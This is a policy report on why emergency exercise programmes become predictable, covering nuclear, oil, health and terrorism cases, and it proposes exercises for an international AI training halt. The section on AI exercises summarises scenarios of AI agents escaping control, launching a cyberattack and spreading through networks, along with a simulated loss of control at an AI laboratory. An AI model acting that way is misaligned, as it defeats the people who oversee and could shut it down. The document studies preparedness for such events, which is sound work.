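Well before 2011, people inside the programme had recognised that the scenarios needed attention. FEMA's strategic review, published in the Federal Register (1998), recommended changes to exercise scenarios and more participation by federal agencies. In June 2006 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to work with the Department of Homeland Security on scenarios that would not lead players to anticipate the next step. They asked for scenarios that included security events and radioactive releases of different sizes, from little or none to large.

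The industry offered to make the changes voluntarily. All operators of power reactors told the NRC that they would improve their exercise programmes, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote guidance for attack drills. The NRC endorsed this guidance for a pilot programme in 2008.

The NRC accepted that a voluntary programme could succeed but decided to make a rule anyway, because it could not force operators to keep voluntary improvements or apply them consistently at every site. This reason is convincing when the danger is that exercises will decline over time, since enthusiasm for a new kind of exercise is likely to be greatest soon after the event that inspired it. Under a voluntary programme, a company could have adopted attack drills in 2006 and dropped them in 2016 without breaking any promise that the NRC could enforce.

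The new requirements are in Appendix E of the NRC's licensing regulations. Over each eight-year cycle, a plant's graded exercises must include:

1. a hostile action directed at the site;
2. an event with no release, or one too small to require protective measures for the public;
3. an emergency that begins in one of the two highest classes or reaches one rapidly;
4. the use of special procedures for coping with the loss of large areas of the plant to fire or explosions;
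5. the use of outside resources in the plant's own response.

The second and third requirements address the patterns players had learned. If some exercises end without a significant release, staff have a reason to keep trying to prevent one. They also cannot rely on having an hour or two of minor problems to get ready, because some exercises begin with a serious emergency.

Operators must send the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise and keep a record of which elements they have used. The NRC can therefore object to an easy scenario in advance, and it can check the record years later, even if the people who wrote the scenario have left.

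More than nine years could pass between the commissioners' instruction and the first exercise it required. NRC and FEMA staff held 11 public meetings on the proposed rule, and the NRC identified 687 separate comments. The rule took effect in December 2011, and operators had until the end of 2015 to hold their first graded attack exercise at each site. The process was slow partly because the two agencies had to change their arrangements together, since FEMA had its own manual for state and local exercises.

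The exercises are still partly predictable. A plant normally holds four graded exercises in eight years, so it has to combine some of the five elements. By the fourth exercise, a player who has kept track can predict which elements are left. Operators still write the scenarios, too. The NRC's review is a useful check, but a planner who knows the plant well may be able to include every required element without testing the plant's weakest shift or least reliable system. An outside author could add one surprise to each exercise, within safety limits, without rewriting the whole scenario.

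### Judging the effect

The NRC expected the rule to improve the response to all kinds of accident and to reverse any trend towards preconditioning. It published this prediction before the new exercises began, so the prediction is not evidence that the change worked.

The grading system does at least produce the right kind of data to find out. A study could compare each plant's last exercise under the old rules with its first attack exercise, then track the findings through the next cycle. An initial rise in findings would suggest that the new scenarios had exposed faults that the old ones missed. A later fall would be harder to interpret, because responders might have improved or operators might have learned how to prepare for the new list of scenarios.

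The number of repeat findings would be more informative than the total number of findings. State and local officials have to correct a Level 2 finding by the next exercise, so evaluators can check then whether the correction worked. Few international programmes give outsiders such a clear way to check whether problems have been fixed.

Real emergencies provide another test because no planner chooses how they begin. Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC identified 13 events in which an operator failed to declare an emergency or took too long to do so. The country had 104 commercial reactors at the time, so this was about one case for every 80 years of reactor operation. The share of real emergencies that operators declared late would be a more useful measure than this low rate.

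The 13 cases also show that a plant could practise declarations regularly and still get one wrong. Staff in an exercise know that an emergency is coming, but in a real event they first have to recognise that something unusual has become an emergency. The NRC did not blame these delays on predictable scenarios. It dealt with late declarations in a separate part of the 2011 rule, so any later improvement could have come from that part.

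#### Objections to the system

The objection best supported by the NRC's own account is that operators prepare their exercises for the grader. The 2011 rule changes what they have to prepare for, but they still know the date and the criteria. This is less of a problem when the criterion is the skill itself. If a plant trains its staff intensively to notify the state within the time limit, the public benefits even if the plant's motive is a good grade. Preparing for the grader is a bigger problem when the score is used to measure a broader ability, such as recognising an unfamiliar accident.

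High pass rates may only mean that operators are well practised. But once almost every plant passes, the grade no longer helps identify which plants are likely to struggle, so evaluators need harder scenarios.

Critics can also reasonably object that each exercise takes the time of plant staff, county officials and federal evaluators, and that one set of detailed rules may not suit every site. The NRC accepted the argument about local differences in 2011, when it declined to set standard staffing numbers for all plants. But when some commenters suggested that guidance would be enough for its new staffing analysis, the NRC replied that it needed a requirement it could enforce.

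### Proposed changes in 2026

The cost argument now has much more influence. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC responded to part of the order on 1 July 2026 with a package of proposals, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It estimates that the whole package, of which emergency preparedness is only one part, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

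The two-yearly exercises would apparently survive. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) mentions more flexibility for exercises held before a plant starts operating, but no change to those at operating plants. The varied scenarios are less certain to survive. According to the NRC (2026), all types of reactor could use "performance-based" emergency planning, in which operators demonstrate results and follow fewer detailed instructions. The agency developed this approach for small and unconventional reactors, and in 2020 it proposed requiring operators who use it to demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises.

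The July proposal would let operators choose the performance-based rules instead of Appendix E, which contains the eight-year list of scenarios. Unless the NRC adds a similar list to those rules, a plant that switched might still have to hold exercises but no longer have to vary them in the same way. A general duty to show an effective response might not stop plants from going back to rehearsing the familiar accident, since operators had been showing an effective response to it for years.

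Several other parts of the package could affect how well exercises find faults.

| Subject | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Zone for planning urgent public protection | Generally about 10 miles around a large plant | Generally 2 to 10 miles; the site boundary for reactors below 300 megawatts of heat |
| State and local plans | Applicants submit them to the NRC | Applicants describe how they coordinated with the governments |
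| Review of the operator's programme | People not responsible for running it must review every part | No such requirement |
| Changes to the emergency plan | Operator checks whether a change makes the plan less effective | This check only for the most important functions |
| Monthly communication tests | With NRC headquarters and the regional centre | With headquarters only |

The last change sensibly drops a routine that serves little purpose. The NRC does not normally staff its regional emergency centres until an event becomes serious, so a monthly test of the connection reveals little about readiness.

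There is also some technical support for smaller zones, as the NRC cites research suggesting that its older estimates of severe accidents were too pessimistic. An operating plant could change its zone only after the state, local and tribal governments concerned agreed. But a smaller zone would probably leave fewer local agencies with urgent duties to practise, and so fewer for FEMA to grade.

The proposal to end independent reviews is harder to defend. The NRC considers them redundant because its own inspectors now oversee the programme. But the law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC has approved inspection changes that cut resources for safety by about 38 per cent and for security by 50 per cent. The security changes include changes to the force-on-force programme, which helped the NRC see the weaknesses in its older exercises. The cuts may not fall heavily on emergency preparedness,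 and a risk-based inspection can be better than a longer one. Even so, they weaken the NRC's argument that its own oversight makes independent reviews redundant.

None of the July changes appears to be final. A second package followed in September, but none of the changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) mentions exercises. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major reactor change finalised under the executive order. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has published a letter of 18 September asking the NRC to justify its changes. The letter supports more efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has assessed the combined effect of 27 separate rulemakings on safety and independent oversight.

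### Power over a licence

The NRC could correct its exercises because plants need its permission to operate. Once it decided that the scenarios were too predictable, it could require every operator to change them, including those that would never have volunteered. The IAEA, by contrast, depends on volunteers to host its full-scale exercises.

The licence also gives the NRC indirect influence over people it does not regulate. It cannot order a county to train more staff or buy new sirens, but if the county's failure puts the plant's licence at risk, the operator has a strong reason to help fix the problem and usually has more money than the county. The drawback is that a government that opposes a plant can use its cooperation as a bargaining tool. In the 1980s New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning for the completed Shoreham plant on Long Island, which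 never entered commercial service.

Shutting down a large reactor is expensive, so operators may doubt that the NRC would do it over an exercise. Smaller penalties, such as a repeat exercise, closer inspection or a published finding, are a more believable threat because they give the NRC an option between a shutdown and doing nothing.

These powers existed throughout the years when the scenarios became predictable, so they were not enough by themselves. Changing the scenarios also took the attacks of 2001, NRC staff who watched new kinds of drill, and commissioners willing to say that people were learning the wrong lessons from the familiar exercises. A treaty body could send observers and criticise a scenario if its members allowed it, but it would have no operating licence to withdraw if a government ignored the criticism.

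## What the cases share, where they differ and why

The NRC could see that its exercises had become predictable, and it had the power to change them. Most of the other organisers lack that power, and outsiders often cannot tell whether their exercises have become predictable. The table compares nine programmes by the four signs of decay. "Present" means that a sign appeared in some important respect, though not necessarily all the time.

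| Programme | Token participation | Safe scenarios | Private results | Recommendations not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil-sharing tests, 1976–1992 | Present: United States, 1985 | Present: 1985 | Absent: GAO published them | Present: fair sharing |
| IEA exercises since 2002 | Unknown | Unknown, though the scope shrank | Present | Unknown |
| IAEA full-scale exercises | Present: most countries in 2013 only confirmed messages | Present: the host always cooperates | Present: no full report after 2013's | Present: few countries register help |
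| WHO-supported exercises, 2016–2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Present: 61 of 117 reports missing | Unknown |
| European Commission health exercises | Unknown | Unknown | Absent: researchers read every report | Unknown: nobody tracked them |
| Crystal, WHO Western Pacific | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present: telephone contact |
| Japan's national drills before 2011 | Unknown | Present: severe accidents left out | Unknown | Unknown |
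| Exercise Cygnus, United Kingdom | Absent | Absent | Present: until the 2020 leak | Present: eight of 22 in Scotland |
| US nuclear plant exercises | Absent | Present: until the 2011 rule | Absent | Unknown: no overall rate |

Thirteen of the 36 entries are "unknown", five of them in the last column. No programme is rated "absent" in that column. An outsider cannot confirm for any of the nine programmes that the responsible bodies carried out the recommendations as a whole.

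The reasons for this ignorance differ. The IEA presumably knows how many countries sent late data, and chooses not to publish the number. The WHO could not publish reports it never received. The European Commission's reports are all available, but most did not name anyone to follow up the recommendations, so there was no record of what happened to those recommendations. More openness would therefore help most at the IEA, while the health programmes would first have to collect the information.

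The table also makes open programmes look worse than secretive ones. The IAEA has four entries of "present", largely because it published two frank evaluations online, while the IEA's current series has only one such entry. Yet the IAEA has held exercises at fairly steady intervals and made them harder, and its main weakness is that many countries do very little in them. The IEA reduced its exercises to a short course and then held none for six years.

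### Theories of ritual

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper. These structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. Close inspection is a threat because it would expose the gap between structure and work, so the organisation keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". It keeps its goals vague, treats inspection as a ceremony and avoids data on results. Hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore cure rates.

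International organisers also prefer to count activity. The IAEA announces how many states took part in an exercise, but not what share of warning points answered its contact tests within 30 minutes. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that the American federal government usually evaluated programmes it only partly controlled, and seldom those it ran alone. Nuclear exercises follow this pattern, since outside examiners grade plant operators and American local governments but not Japan's national government.

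The theory fits AST-5 less well, because it describes people who mostly act in good faith and avoid looking too closely. The Energy Department's lawyers found a flaw in the mandatory orders and advised against a test requirement that might reveal it. The theory also does not explain why the IAEA made its exercises harder after 2013, even though it could have kept up appearances with the old ones.

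Clarke, also a sociologist, focuses on disaster plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999), and calls a plan a "fantasy document" if it has no chance of working but still serves as a symbol of control. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* gives an example from Alaska, where the oil industry claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In its documents, the industry assumed that only 2.5 per cent of the oil would escape recovery, evaporation and chemical treatment. Clarke counts a recovery of 20 per cent as success, and says that nobody had ever achieved it on open water. The planners had based their plan for a huge spill on assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered water, and the government approved it.

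Japan best fits the idea that exercises serve to reassure the public. Its nuclear regulator had prepared only for accidents no larger than past ones, and the power companies had assured the public that the plants were safe. The IEA's current exercises fit less well, because few people outside energy ministries and oil companies have heard of them. Cygnus also fits badly. The exercise showed that Britain's plans were inadequate, so if officials wanted to reassure the public, they had to withhold the report.

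It is less clear whether fantasy documents do harm. In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) found that Clarke wavers between two views: that organisations carry on as before, or that the plans make them less vigilant. The NRC's concern about "preconditioning" supports the second view, since staff who rehearse the same pattern may come to expect it. However, the agency based this concern on the design of the exercises, not on an accident that staff had mishandled because of preconditioning.

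Reports written afterwards can also be symbolic. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that officials often produce them to prove that someone in authority has "done something". The British government's statement that it had "acted on each" of the Cygnus recommendations sounds like an example, although the draft pandemic law was a real result.

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) better explains the nuclear plants. It argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that an audit can distort the organisation it examines. The implausible accident scenarios that operators wrote to suit their graders are a good example. The argument explains little about the IEA or the WHO, because neither has an outside examiner to please.

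### Turnover, cost and the lack of a recent crisis

A programme can also decay for reasons we can explain without a theory of ritual. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of obstacle to reviews of real emergencies. People worry about liability, politics and national security, and they lack time, experience and analytical skills. A health ministry that isn't trying to hide anything can still produce a useless report because it has no trained evaluator.

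Staff turnover contributed to the problem in Britain, where some pandemic plans existed only in the memories of departing staff. Cost helps explain why the oil-sharing tests ended and why few countries offer to host a full-scale nuclear exercise. It cannot explain why the IEA stopped its email test, or why callers in the Crystal exercise still cannot reach some focal points by telephone.

The lack of a recent crisis may delay fixes more than cost does, as events in Manchester suggest. In May 2016 the city's emergency services held a counter-terrorism exercise called Winchester Accord, in which firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. According to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, a fire service manager emailed the police within days about the breakdown in communication. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. By the end of that month, the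 emergency services had a shared radio channel, which their control rooms tested three times a day. A dedicated line to the police duty officer followed in June, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service. The services made these changes within weeks of the attack, so neither cost nor technical difficulty can explain the year's delay.

Yet a crisis does not always help. Even after the 2007 earthquake in Niigata, Japan's nuclear regulator reportedly advised against using an earthquake scenario for an exercise there. The 2022 oil crisis probably delayed the IEA's next exercise by keeping its staff busy.

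A missing report or an easy scenario can result from organisers' motives or from a lack of resources, so it is hard to tell which was the cause. Internal papers from the United States and Japan show officials protecting a policy or a reputation. But investigators usually obtain such papers after something has gone wrong, so the cases in them may not be typical.

### Do exercises improve a real response?

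There is little good research on this. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found many reports of immediate benefits, such as greater confidence and a better understanding of roles, but called the published evidence on long-term effects "very limited". About three-quarters of the studies they reviewed came from the United States. The research has not improved much since. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looked for evidence on how to run exercises well and found only 15 suitable studies. Ten described a single exercise, and many relied on its designers' opinions. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

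The evidence for debriefing is stronger. Stoto and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies in which people who discussed their performance afterwards did about 25 per cent better than a control group. However, some of these studies used simulators or games rather than real work, and some relied on people's ratings of their own performance. Stoto and colleagues knew of no systematic research on whether debriefing improves the response to public health emergencies.

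#### Two sets of exercises before one attack

The Manchester bombing allowed a rare comparison. Hospitals in the area had taken part in two exercises in March 2017, two months before the bombing. Elsa was a tabletop exercise, while Socrates simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 imaginary casualties. Both rehearsed a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would receive.

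Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50, but this was the only significant difference among 18 measures of how the response had gone. Those who had taken part rated their own performance and their organisation's coordination about as highly as those who had not.

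In interviews, staff said that managers used the new distribution plan on the night because Socrates had given them confidence in it. One participant kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, which they had learned to do in the exercise, and believed this saved lives.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence", which is too generous. All the data came from staff who volunteered to answer and judged their own work, and most of the survey measures showed no effect. The survey could still have missed a real benefit, because staff who had practised helped colleagues who had not, which would have made the two groups look more alike. The most convincing evidence is the distribution plan, because the hospitals tested it, gained confidence in it and used it within two months.

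The police had also practised, with worse results. In Winchester Accord, the officer in charge of the first response had too many tasks to manage. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the chair of the public inquiry found the officer on duty on the night of the bombing had the same problem. Another exercise, in July 2016, had simulated an attack in the same part of the arena, according to The Independent. The chief constable later admitted, "We did not act upon learning from previous exercises" (Police Professional, *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*).

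The contrast is partly due to different kinds of evidence. Health workers described their own successes in a voluntary survey, whereas a public inquiry looked for police failures. The hospitals and the police also had different tasks. Still, holding an exercise was not enough by itself. The hospitals had exercised recently and used what they had learned, while the police had ten months or more to correct a known fault and did not.

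### What scripted exercises can still do

Exercise programmes were never meant only to find faults, and this is the best reply to the idea that they decay. Even a scripted exercise teaches people a procedure and introduces them to colleagues they will need. It may not need to be elaborate. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that cheap simulations could give hospital staff many of the learning benefits of full-scale exercises.

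Several programmes support this defence. Crystal's participants became far better at joining conference calls, and the IEA's 2024 exercise may have helped officials submit their release plans quickly in 2026. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that countries that had exercised together said this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Participants' accounts may be less useful for finding faults, since those in the exercises it describes gave their lowest ratings to the identification of key gaps.

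The defence is strongest where the real task closely resembles the rehearsed one, such as submitting a form or joining a call. It is weaker for decisions, as when Japan's government delayed a declaration of emergency that the prime minister had rehearsed months earlier. People also forget their training or leave, so the defence cannot excuse the IEA's six-year gap.

A programme that only trains people can therefore be worthwhile. But it gives governments no good reason to say, as the IEA's members did after AST-5, that the system has shown it can handle a large disruption.

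### Exposure and candour

Exercises have the most effect when someone has to answer for the results. Criticism of AST-4 led the United States to change its policy on emergency oil stocks within a year, and American plant operators have to correct their faults because they need a licence. But anyone who may have to answer for a bad result also has a reason to make the next exercise easier, as the United States did in AST-5. Rouse and Parker, drawing on their work as practitioners, likewise say in *Crisis exercises* that exercises too often "play safe", with scenarios that participants can already handle, and that organisations fear losing face.

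Accountability can also affect what people are willing to consider afterwards. Stoto and colleagues cite research on aviation near-misses that used reports by experienced pilots and flight-simulator experiments with students. Pilots who expected to be held accountable wrote less about how the incident could have gone differently, which a useful review needs to cover. The evidence concerns individuals, and governments may behave differently, but it supports the WHO's advice not to use exercises to assign blame.

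Even a frank private report may not lead to prompt action. Cygnus produced one, but Scotland still had not completed the recommendations more than three years later. Countries can also be candid in published reports. Romania graded itself "unsatisfactory" in the IAEA's 2005 report, although few countries supplied grades.

Whether an exercise becomes a ritual depends largely on whether the people it might embarrass can alter the next one. The United States could, because the IEA needed its largest member to take part. American plant operators wrote themselves convenient scenarios, but they could not stop the NRC from changing the rules. Crystal's published totals do little to embarrass any one country, so each country has little reason to weaken the test and is under little pressure to fix its telephone contact.

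An international organiser finds this conflict especially hard to avoid because the governments whose failure would do the most damage are often the ones it most needs to keep in the agreement. Those governments therefore have the most influence over how hard the exercises are.

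## Keeping an AI halt exercise programme from decaying

Governments, think tanks and AI companies have rehearsed several kinds of AI emergency since 2024. No published account describes a rehearsal of an agreed halt to training, but the exercises already include some practices that a halt programme would have to avoid.

### AI exercises held so far

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise in which 10 to 16 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a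 week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses they favoured for different culprits were incompatible. They also wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Such a plan is relevant to a halt, but the players wanted it for switching off AI that was already loose, and nobody had to stop a training run. Because the format requires no preparation, RAND can repeat it with many different groups, but the players bring no plans of their own that could fail.

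*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND's European branch used a similar method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

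The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. A halt could fail for any of these reasons. However, the scenario involved the misuse of finished models, not the training of new ones.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published much less about its four-hour tabletop exercise in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies responded to a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. The agency did not disclose the scenario, and Axios describes withholding it as standard practice. An official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact, and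 the agency planned to use the lessons in a playbook. Outsiders could later read the playbook, but without the scenario they could not judge whether the exercise had been difficult.

A simulation in Washington in April 2025 came closer to the subject of a halt. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and some participants played foreign governments, including China's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that one participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

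Several international events in 2026 included shorter or less detailed exercises. UNICC (2026), the United Nations system's computing centre, held a tabletop exercise in Geneva on 6 May about an AI-accelerated cyber crisis. The Council of Councils' *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report 2026* (2026) mentions a tabletop on the geopolitics of advanced AI at a meeting of 33 people from 18 countries. In July, Bath Spa University held a 45-minute session on using simulations to test AI policy at the Geneva headquarters of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

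*Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), the ITU's announcement of that session, argues that governments routinely write treaties and other AI frameworks without testing them under the conditions in which they must work. Its claim that no method exists for testing governance itself is too strong, since the IEA's members tested a treaty's rules seven times in their oil-sharing exercises.

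### Drills that companies promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* recommended "safety drills" at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and test how the company's response would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. The next version, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, included a decision to "deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was turning to a more durable approach, in which it would continuously attack and assess its own safeguards.

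Continuous testing may well find more faults in a model than a yearly drill would. But it cannot show whether executives would delay a profitable product if an evaluation went badly, which the drills were partly meant to test. OpenAI did announce the change, but only as the tenth item in a list of 12. Neither document shows whether OpenAI ever held a drill.

Anthropic came closest to promising a halt exercise. In its May 2025 safety policy, it promised to write procedures for several incident scenarios, including a pause in training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, and to "run exercises to ensure our readiness". These exercises would have involved only one company, with no foreign government to notify or convince. Anthropic did not specify in the policy how often it would hold them or promise to publish the results, so outsiders could not tell from the policy whether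 any had taken place.

*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes recent war games in which leading AI companies seem to be preparing for a political revolt against their products after a disaster. A company might learn from such a game how to deal with an angry Congress, but not how to stop a training run.

### Whether the halt proposals include exercises

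The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous access.

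*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a system for tracing chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export. Neither proposal mentions exercises in its summary. Both focus on preventing or detecting forbidden training, which is reasonable for a first design, but inspectors and duty officers would still need practice.

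*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government hold regular drills and update its plans when they reveal a weakness. An international halt agreement should include a similar duty from the start. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. Governments negotiating a halt in the weeks after a crisis would probably be more willing to accept demanding exercises than they would be five years later.

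The details of an exercise programme depend on the agreement. Suppose the agreement has a secretariat, a body in which governments make decisions, a trigger for a halt, and inspectors who can enter the data centres on a monitoring list.

### Who writes the scenarios

The secretariat knows the procedures best, but if it wrote the scenarios, it would be testing its own work, as the IEA's secretariat does. A government or company knows its own data centre best, but it also has the most to lose from a hard test.

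Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* suggests a public register of emergency plans, in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do if particular events happened. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the events and add new ones in response to drills and real incidents.

An independent panel could easily lack the necessary knowledge. Its members would need to understand how a large training run recovers from a fault, and how an operator might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. Most people with this knowledge work for the companies being tested. Players in RAND's American exercises noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies.

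As a workable compromise, the panel could write the scenario and one engineer from the site could check it for safety. The engineer could remove an event only by giving a written reason, and the secretariat would publish the number of removals each year. Replacing a third of the panel's members every year would bring in new people without losing what the panel had learned.

### Unwelcome events that must recur

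Three events are important enough to include at least once every two years:

- Late notice: a company finds a dangerous capability on Monday, but its government does not tell the other parties until Thursday.
- A refusing state: a government denies inspectors entry, or says that its chips are only running finished models.
- A disputed trigger: the parties disagree about whether the conditions for a halt exist.

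The agreement should specify the events, because organisers under pressure would probably drop them first. American nuclear plants have eight years to work through their required scenarios. An eight-year cycle would be too slow for AI, because better algorithms can make a training threshold obsolete within a few years.

The parties could sincerely disagree about whether a trigger has been met. In an invented example based on Scher and colleagues' limit, a company's records show that a training run has used 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the limit. Inspectors use the number of chips and the electricity they consumed to estimate 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is above it. The exercise would test whether the parties stop the run while they settle the dispute, and who has the authority to decide. The European officials lost time over a similar question.

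Players who know the list will expect these events, so the panel should vary the country affected and the combination of events. A government might also take offence if asked to play the state that refuses. Control staff can play an invented country instead, but that leaves out much of the political difficulty, because confronting a small imaginary state is easier than confronting China or the United States. Governments would probably have to rehearse that confrontation privately, with their own officials playing the other side.

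### Announced or unannounced

Unannounced inspections are most useful for testing basic readiness. An inspector could arrive at a data centre without warning and ask the staff to show, without stopping anything, who would give the order to halt and how the staff would carry it out. The inspection would reveal, for example, if the only engineer who knows the procedure is on holiday.

How the secretariat chooses the sites affects how much surprise remains. In an invented regime with 12 sites, it draws two at random each quarter, and every site can be drawn again. A given site has a 10 in 12 chance of escaping each draw. Over two years, or eight draws, its chance of never being tested is:

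(10/12)⁸ ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent

On average, nearly three of the 12 sites would go two years without a test. Drawing three sites each quarter would reduce each site's chance of going untested that long to 10 per cent, but would require 50 per cent more tests.

The secretariat could instead draw without repeats until it had tested every site. This would take six quarters, but after five of them the last two sites would know they were next. The sites already tested could also relax until the cycle ended. Keeping the draws secret would not prevent this, because each site knows whether it has been tested.

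Combining the methods would be better. Each quarter, one of the two tests could go to a site on a list without repeats, and the other to any of the remaining 11. Every site would then be tested within three years, and no site's staff could relax after its turn. Staff at the last site on the list would still know the quarter of their test, but not the day or hour, so they would have to stay ready for 13 weeks.

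Unannounced tests are less suitable for a real stop. If a large data centre suddenly stopped, it could look like a cyberattack or a secret emergency, and the same building might also run services for hospitals. The secretariat should therefore tell all parties the fortnight in which a stop will take place, but give the exact time only to a safety officer at the site.

### A discussion or a real stop

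Ministers can practise deciding on a halt in a tabletop exercise, but it would not show them whether the computers would stop. An exercise that actually stopped them would show how long an order takes to reach someone who can carry it out, and whether inspectors can confirm the result. It would also test the restart, which matters because companies will resist a halt more strongly if they expect it to ruin their work.

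The cost is easy to estimate for an invented case. Stopping 100,000 chips for six hours takes away 600,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost is:

100,000 × 6 × $3 = $1.8 million

This figure leaves out the cost of restarting. Companies save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. If the last copy was half an hour old at the halt, repeating the lost work would cost another $150,000. If the chips then took two hours to get back to full speed, the delay could cost as much as $600,000 more, bringing the total to $2.55 million. Stopping just after a save would be cheaper but less realistic, since a real order could come at any time.

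An operator could reduce the cost by stopping a small run. Six hours on 1,000 chips would cost only $18,000, and the exercise would be a sensible way to try out the procedure. But it might not reveal problems that appear only at full scale, such as a control system that stops most of the chips and misses the rest.

The exercise should also include a test that the inspectors can fail. Control staff could leave 2,000 of the site's 100,000 chips training while the site appeared to comply, and see whether the inspectors noticed. If the inspectors missed them, the parties would learn that a reported halt might be incomplete.

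Six hours is still much shorter than a real halt, which might last months or years. Staff would not face the growing pressure to resume as customers left and investors complained. Only a discussion can cover that part, so the programme needs both kinds of exercise. One possible timetable, again for the invented regime, is:

| Exercise | Frequency | Warning | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
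| Call to each government's duty officer | Monthly | None | Nobody with authority to act answers within 30 minutes |
| Inspection of halt procedures at two sites | Quarterly | None | Staff cannot show within an hour how they would stop a run |
| Real stop of a large training run | Yearly in each leading AI country | A two-week period | The run continues past the deadline, or inspectors cannot tell whether it has stopped |
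| Tabletop for ministers | Yearly | Exact date | No decision within the time the agreement allows |

### Who grades

Nobody should grade an exercise they wrote or took part in, which rules out the panel and the site's own staff. It is harder to say whether a government would let foreign inspectors judge its most valuable data centres.

Two AI companies have published terms for outside review that a treaty could borrow in part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for public reports on the risks of the company's models, with some redactions to protect sensitive details such as training methods. The company aims to have independent reviewers assess these reports. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that outside organisations would evaluate its models and test its safeguards when it judged that a release warranted this and suitable testers were available. OpenAI publishes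 the results itself and may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An evaluator who is on site for months is harder to mislead than one who visits for a day. But the evaluator may become friendly with the staff or come to depend on the company's goodwill, so the secretariat should move evaluators to another site every couple of years.

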